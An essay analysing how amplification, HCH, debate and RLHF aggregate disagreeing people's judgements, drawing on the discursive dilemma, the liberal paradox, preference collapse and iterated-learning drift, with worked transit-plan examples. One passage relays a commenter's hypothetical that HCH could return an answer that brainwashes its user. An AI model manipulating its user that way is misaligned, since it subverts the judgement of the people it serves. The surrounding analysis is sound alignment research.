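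However, a system that applies the product to one decision at a time can fail the first test of respect. Suppose the same choice comes up twice, and the two people swap places the second time. Choosing X both times gives each of them 9 + 1 = 10, while choosing Y both times gives each of them 8. Both would prefer X twice, but the system picks Y each time. Amplification could easily run into this problem because it breaks large questions into many small ones. To avoid it, the judge would have to apply the product to the whole series of decisions and keep track of who gained from the earlier ones.

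### Which compromise people prefer

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked American adults to choose between the two rules without naming them. Participants imagined that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equally large groups, and had to pick "the best compromise". Depending on the scenario, the proposals would shorten waiting times or journeys, lower the cost of a visit or lengthen lives. In one scenario, the first proposal saved the groups $51, $1 and $1 per visit, the second saved them $1, $101 and $101, and the third saved each group $51. Adding the savings favours the second proposal, while multiplying them favours the third.

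Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart in which the option with the largest sum covered the most area, a three-dimensional chart in which the option with the largest product filled the most volume, or both charts. The table shows how often participants picked each rule's answer when the two rules gave different answers, and how often they picked the shared answer when the rules gave the same one. Someone guessing at random would pick any given option 33 per cent of the time.

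| Visual aid | Product's choice | Sum's choice | Shared choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% | 42% |

People preferred the proposal with the larger product even with the chart that made the one with the larger sum look biggest. But these scenarios used only the values 1, 51 and 101, so the two rules can strictly disagree only when one proposal gives every group 51 and another gives two groups 101 and the third group 1. The participants may simply have liked the equal split, which is easy to spot without a chart.

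Moore and colleagues have some evidence against that explanation. They found the same trend with values drawn at random from 1 to 101. When the product and a sum with a penalty for inequality led to different choices, participants preferred the product's choice, whatever the size of the penalty. The product also beat a rule that considers only the worst-off group. So people probably want a balance between equality and total benefit, and the product describes that balance fairly well. Moore and colleagues don't think that participants were multiplying in their heads.

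The researchers gave the same scenarios to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. GPT-4, the best performer, favoured the product over the sum even more strongly than people did. But when both rules gave the same answer, GPT-4 picked it more often than chance in only one of the four conditions, where the prompt described the product. It did better with random values, and smaller models performed close to chance. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 chose options because they were fair compromises, and newer models may behave differently.

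No other team seems to have published a direct replication. *Perceptions of Compromise* (Moore, Levine and Choi, 2024) is an earlier abstract of the same research. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) compares people's and models' judgements of identical allocations, but it puts the models in the position of a recipient, so it addresses a different question.

Because all the groups were the same size, the experiment also didn't test how people would treat a small minority. For groups of different sizes, Moore and colleagues' formula raises each group's gain to the power of its share of the population. Suppose a transit plan with lifts gives wheelchair users, who are two per cent of riders, a gain of 51 and everyone else a gain of 50. Removing the lifts would cut the wheelchair users' gain to 1. This would increase the sum if every other rider gained slightly more than 1 extra unit, and the product if they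 gained slightly more than 4. The product protects the minority better, but a modest benefit to the majority still outweighs the loss of nearly everything the minority stood to gain.

### Where the negotiation starts

The product measures gains from a starting point, so changing the starting point can change the winner. In the choice between X and Y, if failed talks would leave the first person with 3 units and the second with nothing, the first person's gain falls from 9 to 6 under X and from 4 to 1 under Y. The products are now 6 × 1 = 6 for X and 1 × 4 = 4 for Y, so X wins, and the first person's better fallback has turned an equal division into a very unequal one. For the same reason, the car-owning commuters got three times as much of the transit budget as the night-shift workers.

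Moore and colleagues gave every group the same starting point, so their results don't show whether people would still find the product fair when one side begins with a large advantage.

Contractualists reply that agreement justifies a norm only if the conditions were fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe two versions. In one, everyone must benefit relative to a fair starting position. In the other, the norm must be justifiable to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject, so a commuter couldn't win the argument just by pointing out that he owns a car. Either version might lead a judge to treat the two sides as if they had equal fallbacks, which would give each side 50 of the 100 units.

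But the commuters really can drive, and they would get 60 by refusing the deal, so they have no selfish reason to accept 50. If the system imposes the equal division anyway, it relies on a judgement that their refusal would be unreasonable. That judgement may well be right, but it concerns what each side is entitled to, and somebody has to make it before the negotiation can start. The commuters can read and challenge it if the city writes it into a norm, but if one judge makes it while answering a subquestion deep in an amplification tree, they may never find out that it decided the result.

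## Whether a question can be split among people who disagree

In amplification as Christiano and colleagues first described it, one expert guides the whole tree of subquestions, so every answer in it reflects the same person's views. A city would more likely divide the work among many people. One might judge what commuters are entitled to, another whether the fares are low enough, and a third whether the stations need lifts. Each answer may be reasonable, but together they can lead to a conclusion that none of these people accepts.

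### The discursive dilemma

Legal scholars found this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a three-judge court that must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. The first judge thinks the contract was valid but sees no breach. The second sees a breach but thinks the contract was invalid. The third accepts both points. If the court votes on each point, both pass by two votes to one, and the defendant is liable. If it votes directly on liability, the defendant is not liable, also by two votes to one.

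Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. The general version, which can affect any group that answers linked questions, is called the discursive dilemma. Kornhauser and Sager drew attention to the legal version in 1986, though *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to 1922 and 1952.

Majority votes on the parts of a question can conflict with the answer to the whole, even when everyone agrees on that answer. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though two of the three accept each condition.

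List and Pettit proved that other rules besides majority voting have this problem. Their theorem resembles Arrow's but concerns linked judgements instead of rankings. A group of two or more people judges a list of statements that includes at least P, Q, "P and Q" and the denial of "P and Q". Each person's judgements are complete (she accepts every statement or its denial), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts any statement on the list that follows from others she accepts). No rule can guarantee group judgements with these three properties and also meet the following conditions.

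- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of such individual judgements.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people swap their sets of judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a statement depends only on people's judgements on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The proof for three people is short. Suppose the first accepts both P and Q, the second accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. P, Q, and the denial of "P and Q" each have two supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the group must accept all three statements or none of them. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the group accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, but the group has not accepted P.

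To guarantee complete and consistent views whatever its members think, a group must therefore give up one of the conditions. The original form of amplification gives up anonymity, because only Hugh's judgements count. A tree that sends the parts of a question to people drawn at random treats those people equally but gives up systematicity, because their answers to the parts determine the answer to the whole, even if they would have answered the whole question differently.

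### Five conditions in one tree

Nobody seems to have published an application of these results to amplification. The one here is a deduction from List and Pettit's work and the 2018 designs, and it has no experimental support so far.

Suppose the Questioner splits "Is this transit plan acceptable?" into five conditions: the fares must be low enough, the night service frequent enough, the stations accessible enough, the trams quiet enough and the taxes bearable. All residents agree that a plan must meet all five to be acceptable. They fall into five equal groups, and each group thinks the plan fails a different condition.

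| Group | Fares | Night service | Access | Noise | Taxes | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Support | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% |

The Answerer has learned from residents' answers to the five subquestions. If it always gives the most likely answer, it answers yes to all five, and the Checker combines these answers and approves the plan. This fails the first test of respect because every resident rejects the plan. It happens even though nobody lied, reasoned badly or chose majority voting. If the developers had trained the Answerer on the whole question instead, it would have learned to answer no.

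The city could instead send each condition to a resident drawn at random. The plan then passes only if all five residents say yes, which has a probability of 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. The problem gets worse if the city uses Irving and colleagues' majority vote of several judges for each condition.

| Who answers the conditions | Chance that the plan passes |
|---|---|
| One resident answers all five | 0% |
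| A new resident answers each | 33% |
| A new panel of three votes on each | 58% |
| A new panel of five votes on each | 74% |
| All residents vote on each | 100% |

In this example, larger panels filter out objections as well as the mistakes they are meant to remove. The totals for each condition also don't show how many people accept the whole plan. If the same fifth of residents objected to all five conditions, each total would still be 80 per cent, but 80 per cent of residents would accept the plan. A tree that records only the totals would look the same for that city as for the one where nobody accepts the plan.

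Discussion might help even if it didn't produce agreement. List and Pettit report a theorem that applies when an odd number of people can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. Majority votes on all the questions are then consistent and match the views of the person in the middle. The five groups can't form such a line, because each is alone in rejecting one condition and so would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

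### When splitting makes a group more accurate

On questions of fact, the same arithmetic can favour splitting. List (2005), in *Group knowledge and group rationality*, analyses people who judge each part independently and are right more often than not. Suppose the plan meets five engineering conditions, and each judge has an 80 per cent chance of recognising each one. Only about 33 per cent of the judges will recognise all five, so a large panel that votes on the whole plan will almost certainly reject it. A large panel that votes on each condition will almost certainly correctly approve it. A vote on the whole plan would work only if each judge were right about each condition more than 87 per cent of the time.

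Specialisation can help further. Fifty people who are each right 60 per cent of the time on each of two conditions could split into two groups of 25, with each group judging one condition. List calculates that this improves the group's judgement if specialising raises individual accuracy above about 64 per cent.

In both the engineering example and the residents' dispute, about 80 per cent of people say yes to each part. The group does well to outvote the engineers who say no, because they are mistaken, but the residents who say no have different standards, and outvoting all of them produces a plan that nobody wants. Some recent work on combining answers deals only with mistakes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), for example, assumes that each problem has a single correct answer. Because AI agents with similar training may share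 an error that wins the vote, its method looks for the points where their reasoning diverges and examines the evidence there. This suits a mathematics problem, but in the residents' dispute there may be no faulty step to find.

Researchers who grade AI output already collect judgements part by part. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) had three annotators each judge 1,152 combinations of a response and a criterion, and used the majority on each criterion as its reference. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) took expert majorities both on overall preference and on separate criteria, and these could conflict as the court's majorities do. AI judges agreed with the human majority 78 to 84 per cent of the time on whether an answer addressed the requirements, but only 50 to 66 per cent of the time on whether it was clearly executed, which is more subjective. So a model that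 stands in for a panel may be least reliable on the parts that depend on people's standards.

### Who chooses the parts

Whoever splits a question can change the answer even if no one changes their mind. In the transit example, 60 per cent of residents think the plan meets any given pair of conditions, but only 40 per cent think it meets any given three. If the Questioner asks about fares and night service together, then access and noise together, then taxes, the majorities are 60, 60 and 80 per cent, so the plan passes. If it asks about fares, night service and access together, then noise and taxes together, the first part gets only 40 per cent, so the plan fails. Both splits cover all five conditions and look sensible.

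List gives an example in which a committee on air pollution considers three statements: pollution exceeds a certain level, pollution above that level causes disease, and residents face a higher risk of disease. One expert accepts all three, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. The committee could vote on any two statements and deduce the third, but each choice of two leads to a different set of conclusions. List warns that someone could manipulate the outcome by choosing which statements come first.

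An honest Questioner would still have to choose which questions to treat as basic, and people may disagree about that. One resident may judge the parts first and infer her view of the whole from them. A wheelchair user who has used similar stations may be surest that the plan as a whole won't work for her, and infer that the reassuring answer about access must be wrong. List and Pettit find no independent way to tell which statements should serve as premises.

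People may also want to ask about different things. *Questions as cognitive filters* (2025) models a hiring committee whose members care about different issues. The committee's agenda can include only the issues members share or every issue any member raises, and this choice may affect its decision. If each group of residents wanted to ask only about the condition it thinks the plan fails, the shared agenda would be empty. The full agenda would contain all five conditions, and majority votes on them would approve the plan.

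Because the Questioner learns by imitation, a few people who write its training examples could influence how the system splits questions for a whole city. Models already do similar work in evaluation. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editor model split the grading guidelines for three datasets into 75 smaller criteria. The full procedure, which also clarified the wording, made AI judges agree more with each other but not with humans. Agreement on the parts is therefore weak evidence that they are the right parts.

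Irving and colleagues mention that developers could train the Questioner to expose inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers instead of to imitate people. This could help, since the Questioner might then ask about both the five conditions and the whole plan, and show the Checker that the answers conflict. Under the assumption of a single expert, a conflict means that at least one answer is wrong. But in the transit example, every answer accurately reports what most residents think. A Checker who doesn't know this may "correct" one of the five conditions, with no good reason for picking that one.

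### Giving each part to the people it concerns

A city could ask wheelchair users about access and night-shift workers about the timetable, instead of drawing people at random. This would use what each group knows and seems to respect minorities. In the transit example, it would also stop the plan if each condition went to the group that objects to it. But there are 120 ways to give each of the five groups one condition, and in 44 of them no group receives the condition it thinks the plan fails, so the plan passes.

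Dietrich and List (2007), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, proved that giving different people the final say on different questions can conflict with unanimous opinion. Their theorem generalises the economist Amartya Sen's 1970 result on individual rights. It applies when the questions are connected, which roughly means that the answers to any two can constrain each other once the group has answered some of the others. In that case, no rule that works for every combination of views can both give two or more people, or separate groups, the final say on at least one question each and accept everything that all members accept.

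One of their examples is a committee on climate change. Half the members are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed a critical level, and they say yes. The other half are experts on whether emissions above that level would cause warming, and they also say yes. If the committee trusts both groups, it must predict warming. But the first group doubts the causal link and the second doubts that emissions are so high, so every member rejects the prediction. *Respect for experts or respect for unanimity?* (Herzberg, 2014) proves that the same conflict arises when members give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

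The conflict disappears if even one member adopts the experts' answers on all the questions that belong to others. Her views are consistent and include both the experts' answers and every unanimous judgement, so the two can't contradict each other. The conflict also disappears if one member has no opinions that could clash with the experts' answers, or if the questions that different people control don't constrain each other.

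Deferring is often sensible on questions of fact. A commuter can accept an engineer's estimate of what a tunnel will cost, and perhaps a wheelchair user's judgement about whether a station is usable. It is much harder to insist that he also adopt the wheelchair user's view of how much the city should spend on making it usable.

### When a debate turns on one point

The discursive dilemma can also arise when people evaluate arguments. *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (2016) makes this connection when discussing systems with many contributors, such as Wikipedia and online forums. Debate is especially prone to the dilemma because it follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that many judgements require combining different lines of evidence. They propose that one agent summarise the evidence and the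 other challenge any part of the summary, "ultimately zooming in on a single consideration". They expect this to work perfectly when the considerations combine through a simple operation such as addition, but aren't sure that it works in general.

Adding scores also makes it easier to use several judges. Suppose each judge scores every effect of a plan, and the plan's value is the total. The city can average the judges' scores for each effect and add the averages, or average the judges' totals, and get the same result. In a debate, correcting one score changes the total by a known amount. But adding scores assumes that low enough fares can make up for a station without lifts, and residents who treat access as a requirement reject that assumption.

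A debate that examines only one of the five conditions can reach a badly wrong answer. Suppose Alice calls the plan acceptable and Bob disagrees. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, Bob needs to refute only one of Alice's points. If he knows which resident will judge the debate, he can attack the condition that this resident thinks the plan fails, and he always wins. If he has to choose a condition before the city draws a judge at random, he wins only 20 per cent of the time, so both agents learn to call the plan acceptable, although no resident accepts it. A majority vote by a panel of five would raise Alice's chance of winning from 80 to 94 per cent.

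This assumes that the judge rules only on the disputed condition and treats the other four as settled. A judge who considered all five would reject the plan, but that would defeat the purpose of a short debate, which is to spare the judge from examining everything.

For arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that agents state how confident they are in each point. Alice could then say accurately that 80 per cent of residents accept each condition. Bob can't refute any of these claims. He needs to show that different people object to different conditions, which isn't a fact about any single condition. He could do so if the city instead asked "Does anyone accept this plan?", because Alice would have to name a group that does, and Bob could point to the condition that this group thinks the plan fails.

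### One tree per person, and two cheaper remedies

The most direct remedy is to use one person's judgement throughout each tree, as HCH does, and then compare the conclusions. Five trees, one for each group, would all lead to rejecting the plan. Comparing them would also show that the groups had different reasons, which could help planners improve the plan.

The main drawback is the extra work. If a tree contains 1,000 questions and the city wants to include 100 residents, it needs 100,000 answers instead of 1,000. Models could supply most of them, but each resident would need a separate model that imitated her. A personal tree also contains that person's mistakes. In the engineering example, about two trees in three would reject a sound plan.

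Sharing the answers to factual questions would reduce both problems. If 700 of the 1,000 questions concern facts, the city needs one common set of 700 answers and 300 personal answers from each resident, or 30,700 in total. Residents would then defer to others on the facts, which avoids the conflict Dietrich and List describe. But somebody has to decide which questions are factual, which is hard when facts and values are mixed. And if the 100 trees produce different conclusions, the city still needs a rule for combining them.

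It would take less work to let anyone answer the parts and have residents vote only on the final answer. This would also stop the transit plan. But people split a question because they find the whole too hard to judge, and here residents would have to judge the whole again. In one of List's examples, each person has a 54 per cent chance of judging each of two conditions correctly. If both conditions hold, a person has only a 29 per cent chance of recognising this, and a majority becomes less likely to recognise it as the group grows. Residents could read the answers to the parts before voting, but somebody would have to decide whose answers they read. The group would also have no agreed view on the parts, so it couldn't tell planners what to fix.

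Final answers can also conflict with each other. List and Pettit imagine a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide. A city that votes separately on fares, night buses and lifts may face the same constraint when it sets its budget.

The city could also keep the split and then ask people whether they accept the combined answer. The transit plan would fail this check. Checking only the final answer may not be enough, because answers can conflict wherever the tree combines them. If each question has five parts and the splitting goes three levels deep, there are 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 places where this can happen. Checking all of them would require people to judge many more questions, some of which they can't judge well without splitting them.

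Somebody also has to decide what to do when a check fails. The city could reject the plan, or it could keep the approval and overrule the people who rejected the plan as a whole. It could also reverse its judgement on one of the five conditions, but all five have the same support, so the votes give no reason to choose one over another.

List and Pettit describe a rule that leaves some questions open instead. With k linked questions, the group accepts an answer only if more than (k − 1)/k of its members support it, which guarantees that it never accepts both a statement and its denial. The transit example has six questions (the five conditions and the whole plan), so the threshold is five-sixths, or about 83 per cent. All five conditions fall just short, while everyone agrees that the plan is unacceptable. The city would reject the plan and report that residents dispute the conditions, which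 passes the third test of respect. But with 1,000 linked questions the threshold rises to 99.9 per cent, and most questions that people care about would stay open.

A failed check doesn't prove that residents' standards differ. In the engineering example, two-thirds of judges would reject a plan that meets all the conditions. The city could ask each person who rejects the whole plan to name the condition it fails, then have that person judge a debate about it. A resident who thinks the night buses are too infrequent may have misread the timetable, and a debate could show her the mistake. If she has read it correctly and still can't get home from work, asking a larger panel won't make the service acceptable to her.

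## Whether minority preferences survive repeated training

One round of training can preserve the night workers' view but begin a process that removes it. In amplification, each round trains the Answerer on answers that its previous version helped to produce, so a small bias towards one side can grow. Suppose that 60 per cent of residents want cheaper fares and 40 per cent want the night bus, and that they know the facts and nobody changes their mind. The first version of the Answerer learns from them and recommends cheaper fares 60 per cent of the time. Its recommendations ten rounds later depend on how the developers turn its answers into new training data.

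### Keeping the majority of three answers

Any single answer from a model may be a mistake, so a Checker might ask the Answerer the same question three times and keep the answer that comes up at least twice. If a share p of the answers recommends fares, all three recommend fares with probability p³, and exactly two do with probability 3p²(1 − p). The kept answer therefore recommends fares with probability 3p² − 2p³. If the next version learns to give the kept answers in the same proportions, this becomes its share of answers recommending fares.

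| Round | Cheaper fares | Night bus |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Forty per cent of residents want the bus, but only about 3 per cent of answers recommend it after five rounds of training, and only 0.2 per cent after six. An even split would stay even on average, but any lead grows, at first by about half in each round, so a split of 51 to 49 reaches 98 to 2 in 11 rounds. Smaller minorities shrink much faster. An answer that 2 per cent of people give falls to about 0.1 per cent after one round and to about 1 in 238,000 after two.

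This is the calculation behind Condorcet's jury theorem, which supports using majority votes to settle questions of fact. Suppose the question is whether the tram will cost more than £500 million, and 60 per cent of the Answerer's answers are correct. Five rounds raise its accuracy to 97 per cent. Each final answer is in effect the result of nested votes over 3⁵ = 243 of the original answers.

The procedure treats a mistake about the tram's cost the same way as a preference for the night bus, because each is the answer that 40 per cent give. Developers who measured only how often the answers agreed would see the same improvement in both cases, although the theorem applies only to the question about cost.

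Even on questions of fact, the improvement isn't guaranteed. Three samples from one model share the errors it has learned. If 60 per cent of its answers rest on the same misreading of a forecast, 97 per cent will be wrong after five rounds.

Changing the question could make the procedure protect the minority. If the developers ask how residents are divided, "60 per cent want fares and 40 per cent want the bus" is a factual answer, and the majority of three will preserve it as long as most samples give it. If 90 per cent of first-round answers mention the division, 97 per cent will after the next round. But if only 30 per cent mention it, because most judges name their favourite plan instead, that share falls to 4 per cent after three rounds. The Answerer would then fail the third test of respect, although it passed some of the time at the start.

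### Copying the split

The Checker could instead pass on one answer at random, and the Answerer could learn to reproduce the proportions in its training data. On average, the split then stays at 60 to 40. In any particular run, though, the split will drift, because each round trains on a limited number of answers. With 100 answers per round, the share for fares typically moves by √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, in the first round. After ten rounds it has typically moved by about 15 points, since each round starts where the previous one ended. Eventually one of the answers disappears, and it can't come back because no later version is trained on it.

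If developers ran this process many times, fares would end up as the only answer in 60 per cent of the runs and the bus in 40 per cent. The average across runs would still be 60 to 40, but a city would get the result of only one run. Biologists call this kind of random change genetic drift, and *Neutral evolution* (2011) describes how Reali and Griffiths connected it to models of people learning a language from one another.

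Larger samples work well for a group as big as the night workers. With 10,000 answers per round, ten rounds typically move the split by only about 1.5 percentage points. A view that 2 per cent of people hold is much easier to lose. In a sample of 100, it has a 13 per cent chance of not appearing in the first round and roughly a 70 per cent chance of disappearing within ten.

Common settings for generating text also stop a model from reproducing its learned probabilities exactly. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) generated training text at a temperature of 0.8. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its likelier outputs, and a temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. For a one-word answer, a temperature of 0.8 raises the odds to the power 1/0.8, so a 60 to 40 split becomes 62 to 38 after one round and about 98 to 2 after ten. The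 paper also used nucleus sampling, which chooses only among the likeliest continuations that together cover 95 per cent of the probability. If one answer has 98 per cent, this setting would remove the other in a single round.

### A penalty for leaving the reference model

The Answerer can learn from rewards instead of by imitation. In Christiano's HCH post, the ideal version of this is max-HCH, a system that maximises the evaluation given by a person who can consult the same system. Developers who train on rewards usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from a reference model, typically the version from before reward training, to discourage it from exploiting flaws in the reward.

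If training works perfectly, the probability of an answer y is proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β), where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of giving y, r(y) is the reward for y, and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the reference model recommends fares and the bus equally often. A reward model fitted to the residents' choices gives fares a higher reward than the bus, by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

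With β = 1, the odds for fares are e^0.405 = 1.5, so the trained model keeps the 60/40 split. With β = 0.5, it recommends fares 69 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it recommends fares about 98 per cent of the time. The reward model is exactly right in all three cases. It scores fares higher, as a majority vote or the Borda count would with only two options. Lowering β lightens the penalty, which lets training turn a small lead in score into a near-certain recommendation.

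The result also depends on the reference model. If the reference model recommends the bus 80 per cent of the time, training with β = 1 produces a model that recommends fares only 27 per cent of the time, so the majority loses most of its influence. If the reference model instead recommends fares 80 per cent of the time, the trained model does so 86 per cent of the time.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences. They prove that the distortion persists even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, and that replacing the usual penalty for departing from the starting model with others of the same general family doesn't remove it. With no penalty, the model always gives the answer the majority prefers, even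 if that majority is only 51 per cent.

Xiao and colleagues also looked for collapse in two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two replies and compared how strongly the reference model and the reward model favoured one over the other. The reference model's relative probabilities were very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were more evenly spread. They suspect that length is part of the reason, because a longer reply's probability is the product of more probabilities, which makes any particular long reply very unlikely.

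That explanation makes the result less alarming for opinions than it first looks. A model may assign a far lower probability to one long text in favour of the night bus than to one short text in favour of fares, and still recommend the bus quite often, because thousands of different texts can recommend it.

The proposed correction, preference matching, replaces the penalty with a bonus of −log π(y), where π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving the answer, so rarer answers get a larger bonus. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to e^r, whatever probabilities the reference model assigns, and the split in the transit example is 60 to 40.

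The first version of the correction produced poor text, probably because the bonus encourages variety among all possible strings, and vastly more of them are meaningless than meaningful. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, which is generally lower for better text, was 2,344, against about 7 with ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to text that is reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest. The mismatch between each trained model's preferences and the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

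Despite these real improvements, more than half of the mismatch remained in both models. Training also aimed to match the reward model's preferences rather than people's, so the trained model would learn any mistakes the reward model made about the residents. The restricted version does little for views that the reference model almost never expresses, because the ordinary penalty still applies to them. Wheelchair users' views might easily be among these.

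Xiao and colleagues analyse a single round of reward training, but their formula also shows what could happen over several. If every round uses the original, even-handed reference model and β = 1, the split stays at 60 to 40. If each round instead uses the previous round's model as its reference, the odds for fares grow by a factor of 1.5 every time. The share for fares rises from 60 per cent to 69, 77, 84 and 88 over the first five rounds and reaches 98 per cent in the tenth, the same share that one round with β = 0.1 would produce. Updating the reference therefore cuts the night workers' share from 40 per cent to 2, though it may seem like routine maintenance because the newest model is usually the best one available.

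### Drift towards the learner's prior

The models so far start from residents' views and exaggerate or blur them. Repeated training could also replace those views with something the learner had from the start. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied this possibility in iterated learning, where people learn a language from others who learned it the same way. Each learner hears some sentences, works out which language probably produced them, and produces sentences for the next learner.

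Each learner in this model starts with a prior, a probability for each language before hearing anything, and updates it using Bayes' rule. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if each learner then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, the chain eventually produces each language with its prior probability, whatever language the first learner used. If learners hear more sentences, the chain changes more slowly but still reaches the same distribution, because every learner applies the same prior again while the influence of the original data keeps shrinking.

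Their example with two languages also applies to two policies. Suppose that when the old version of the Answerer puts fares first, the new version puts the bus first 1 per cent of the time, and that the opposite switch happens 4 per cent of the time. In the long run, the chance that a version puts fares first is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01), or 80 per cent. The residents' 60/40 split doesn't affect this result, but it does affect the early rounds, because the gap to 80 per cent shrinks by only 5 per cent per round. If the chance starts at 60 per cent, it reaches 68 per cent after ten rounds and 78 per cent after fifty.

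If learners instead always choose the most probable language, the outcome depends on how much data passes between them as well as on the prior. With very little data, each learner would choose the language with the highest prior probability, so even a slight bias in the prior would make that language universal.

There is some evidence that the basic effect occurs in people. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish and colleagues (2007) had participants learn a mathematical relationship from the answers of earlier participants. These chains of learners moved towards people's existing biases, as the theory predicts. According to Guo and colleagues, the chains settled on rising straight lines within one to four generations, whatever the first participants had seen.

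Distillation only partly meets the proof's assumptions. Griffiths and Kalish assume that all learners use the same procedure and each generation has one learner. Amplification normally keeps training a single Answerer that becomes more capable, so it doesn't start each round with the same prior. Developers may also tell the Answerer to give its most likely answer, which is closer to the second version of the theory than the first. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners. That difference may not matter much, since Guo and colleagues cite research in which similar drift appeared in learners that weren't Bayesian.

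The biggest difference between iterated learning and amplification is that amplification includes a person who splits each question and combines the answers, while in iterated learning each learner learns only from the previous one. A night worker in that role could reintroduce the preference for the bus in every round. But models are meant to take over that work, and once they do, no person is left to reintroduce it. Any bias in those models then pushes every round in the same direction.

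Extra training could limit the prior's influence, though perhaps not precisely enough. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) studies training intended to stop the prior from changing a mixture of hypotheses. The method can keep most of the weight on the original hypotheses, but it can't ensure that each keeps its original share. In the city example, fares and the bus would both remain possible answers, but a 60 to 40 split might become 90 to 10.

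### More than one HCH

Griffiths and Kalish's proof also fails if the chain has more than one "sink", a language that every later learner keeps once one learner adopts it. The chain then stays in whichever sink it reaches first, so its starting point has a permanent effect. HCH has a similar problem, because more than one system may fit its definition.

In the comments on Christiano's post, a reader called cousin_it suggested that HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes the person using it into giving the same answer. Or it might return an irrational belief, along with the claim that nobody can communicate the proof. Either would be consistent with the definition of HCH, because the person who consults the machine ends up giving the same answer it does. Christiano agreed that there may be a class of solutions even after the human is specified. He thought that if one of them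 is bad, researchers need to do work to rule it out and shouldn't count on a method happening to find the right one.

His reply applies when the questions aren't well-founded, meaning that a chain of subquestions can go on forever or return to where it began. Other commenters described how to avoid this. Hugh answers a question himself when he can, and otherwise asks the machine only about smaller ones. Every chain then ends in questions he can answer without help, and those answers determine the answers to all the questions above them.

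This works well for a mathematical conjecture, which a person can divide into lemmas. The smaller parts of "How much should the night workers' need count?" are less obvious. Hugh might ask what he would think after reflecting for longer, and the copy who receives that question might ask the same thing. If everyone in the chain adopts whatever answer comes back, "a great deal" and "hardly at all" both satisfy the definition of HCH. In training, the result could then depend on accidents in the first few rounds, when the Answerer's output is mostly noise. Limiting the depth of the tree would produce a single answer, but it would be the one Hugh gives at the bottom without any help.

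### What researchers have measured

Guo and colleagues ran the experiment closest to repeated distillation. They trained a language model on 50,000 passages of text and had it write 50,000 new ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the new passages, and continued this way for ten generations. They used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B and ran each condition five times.

Rare forms declined most. Guo and colleagues divided 50 types of sentence construction into quarters by how common they were and used entropy to measure the variety within each quarter. By LLaMA-2's tenth generation of training, the rarest quarter had kept 32 per cent of its original variety and the most common quarter 88 per cent. Irregular English verb forms declined by 43 per cent. Regular forms had replaced uncommon ones such as "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the end.

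Selecting better text slowed the decline in some respects. In one condition, a larger model scored the passages on whether a reader could extract information from them, whether they were consistent and whether they summarised well, and only the top 70 per cent went into training. Irregular verbs then declined by 15 per cent instead of 43. This filter also preserved the systematic match between form and meaning, which fell to about the same level with a random 70 per cent of passages as with no filter. Selecting for usefulness can therefore protect some uncommon forms, but it wouldn't necessarily protect an uncommon preference, since a summary that leaves out the night bus may be as consistent and easy to read as one that includes it.

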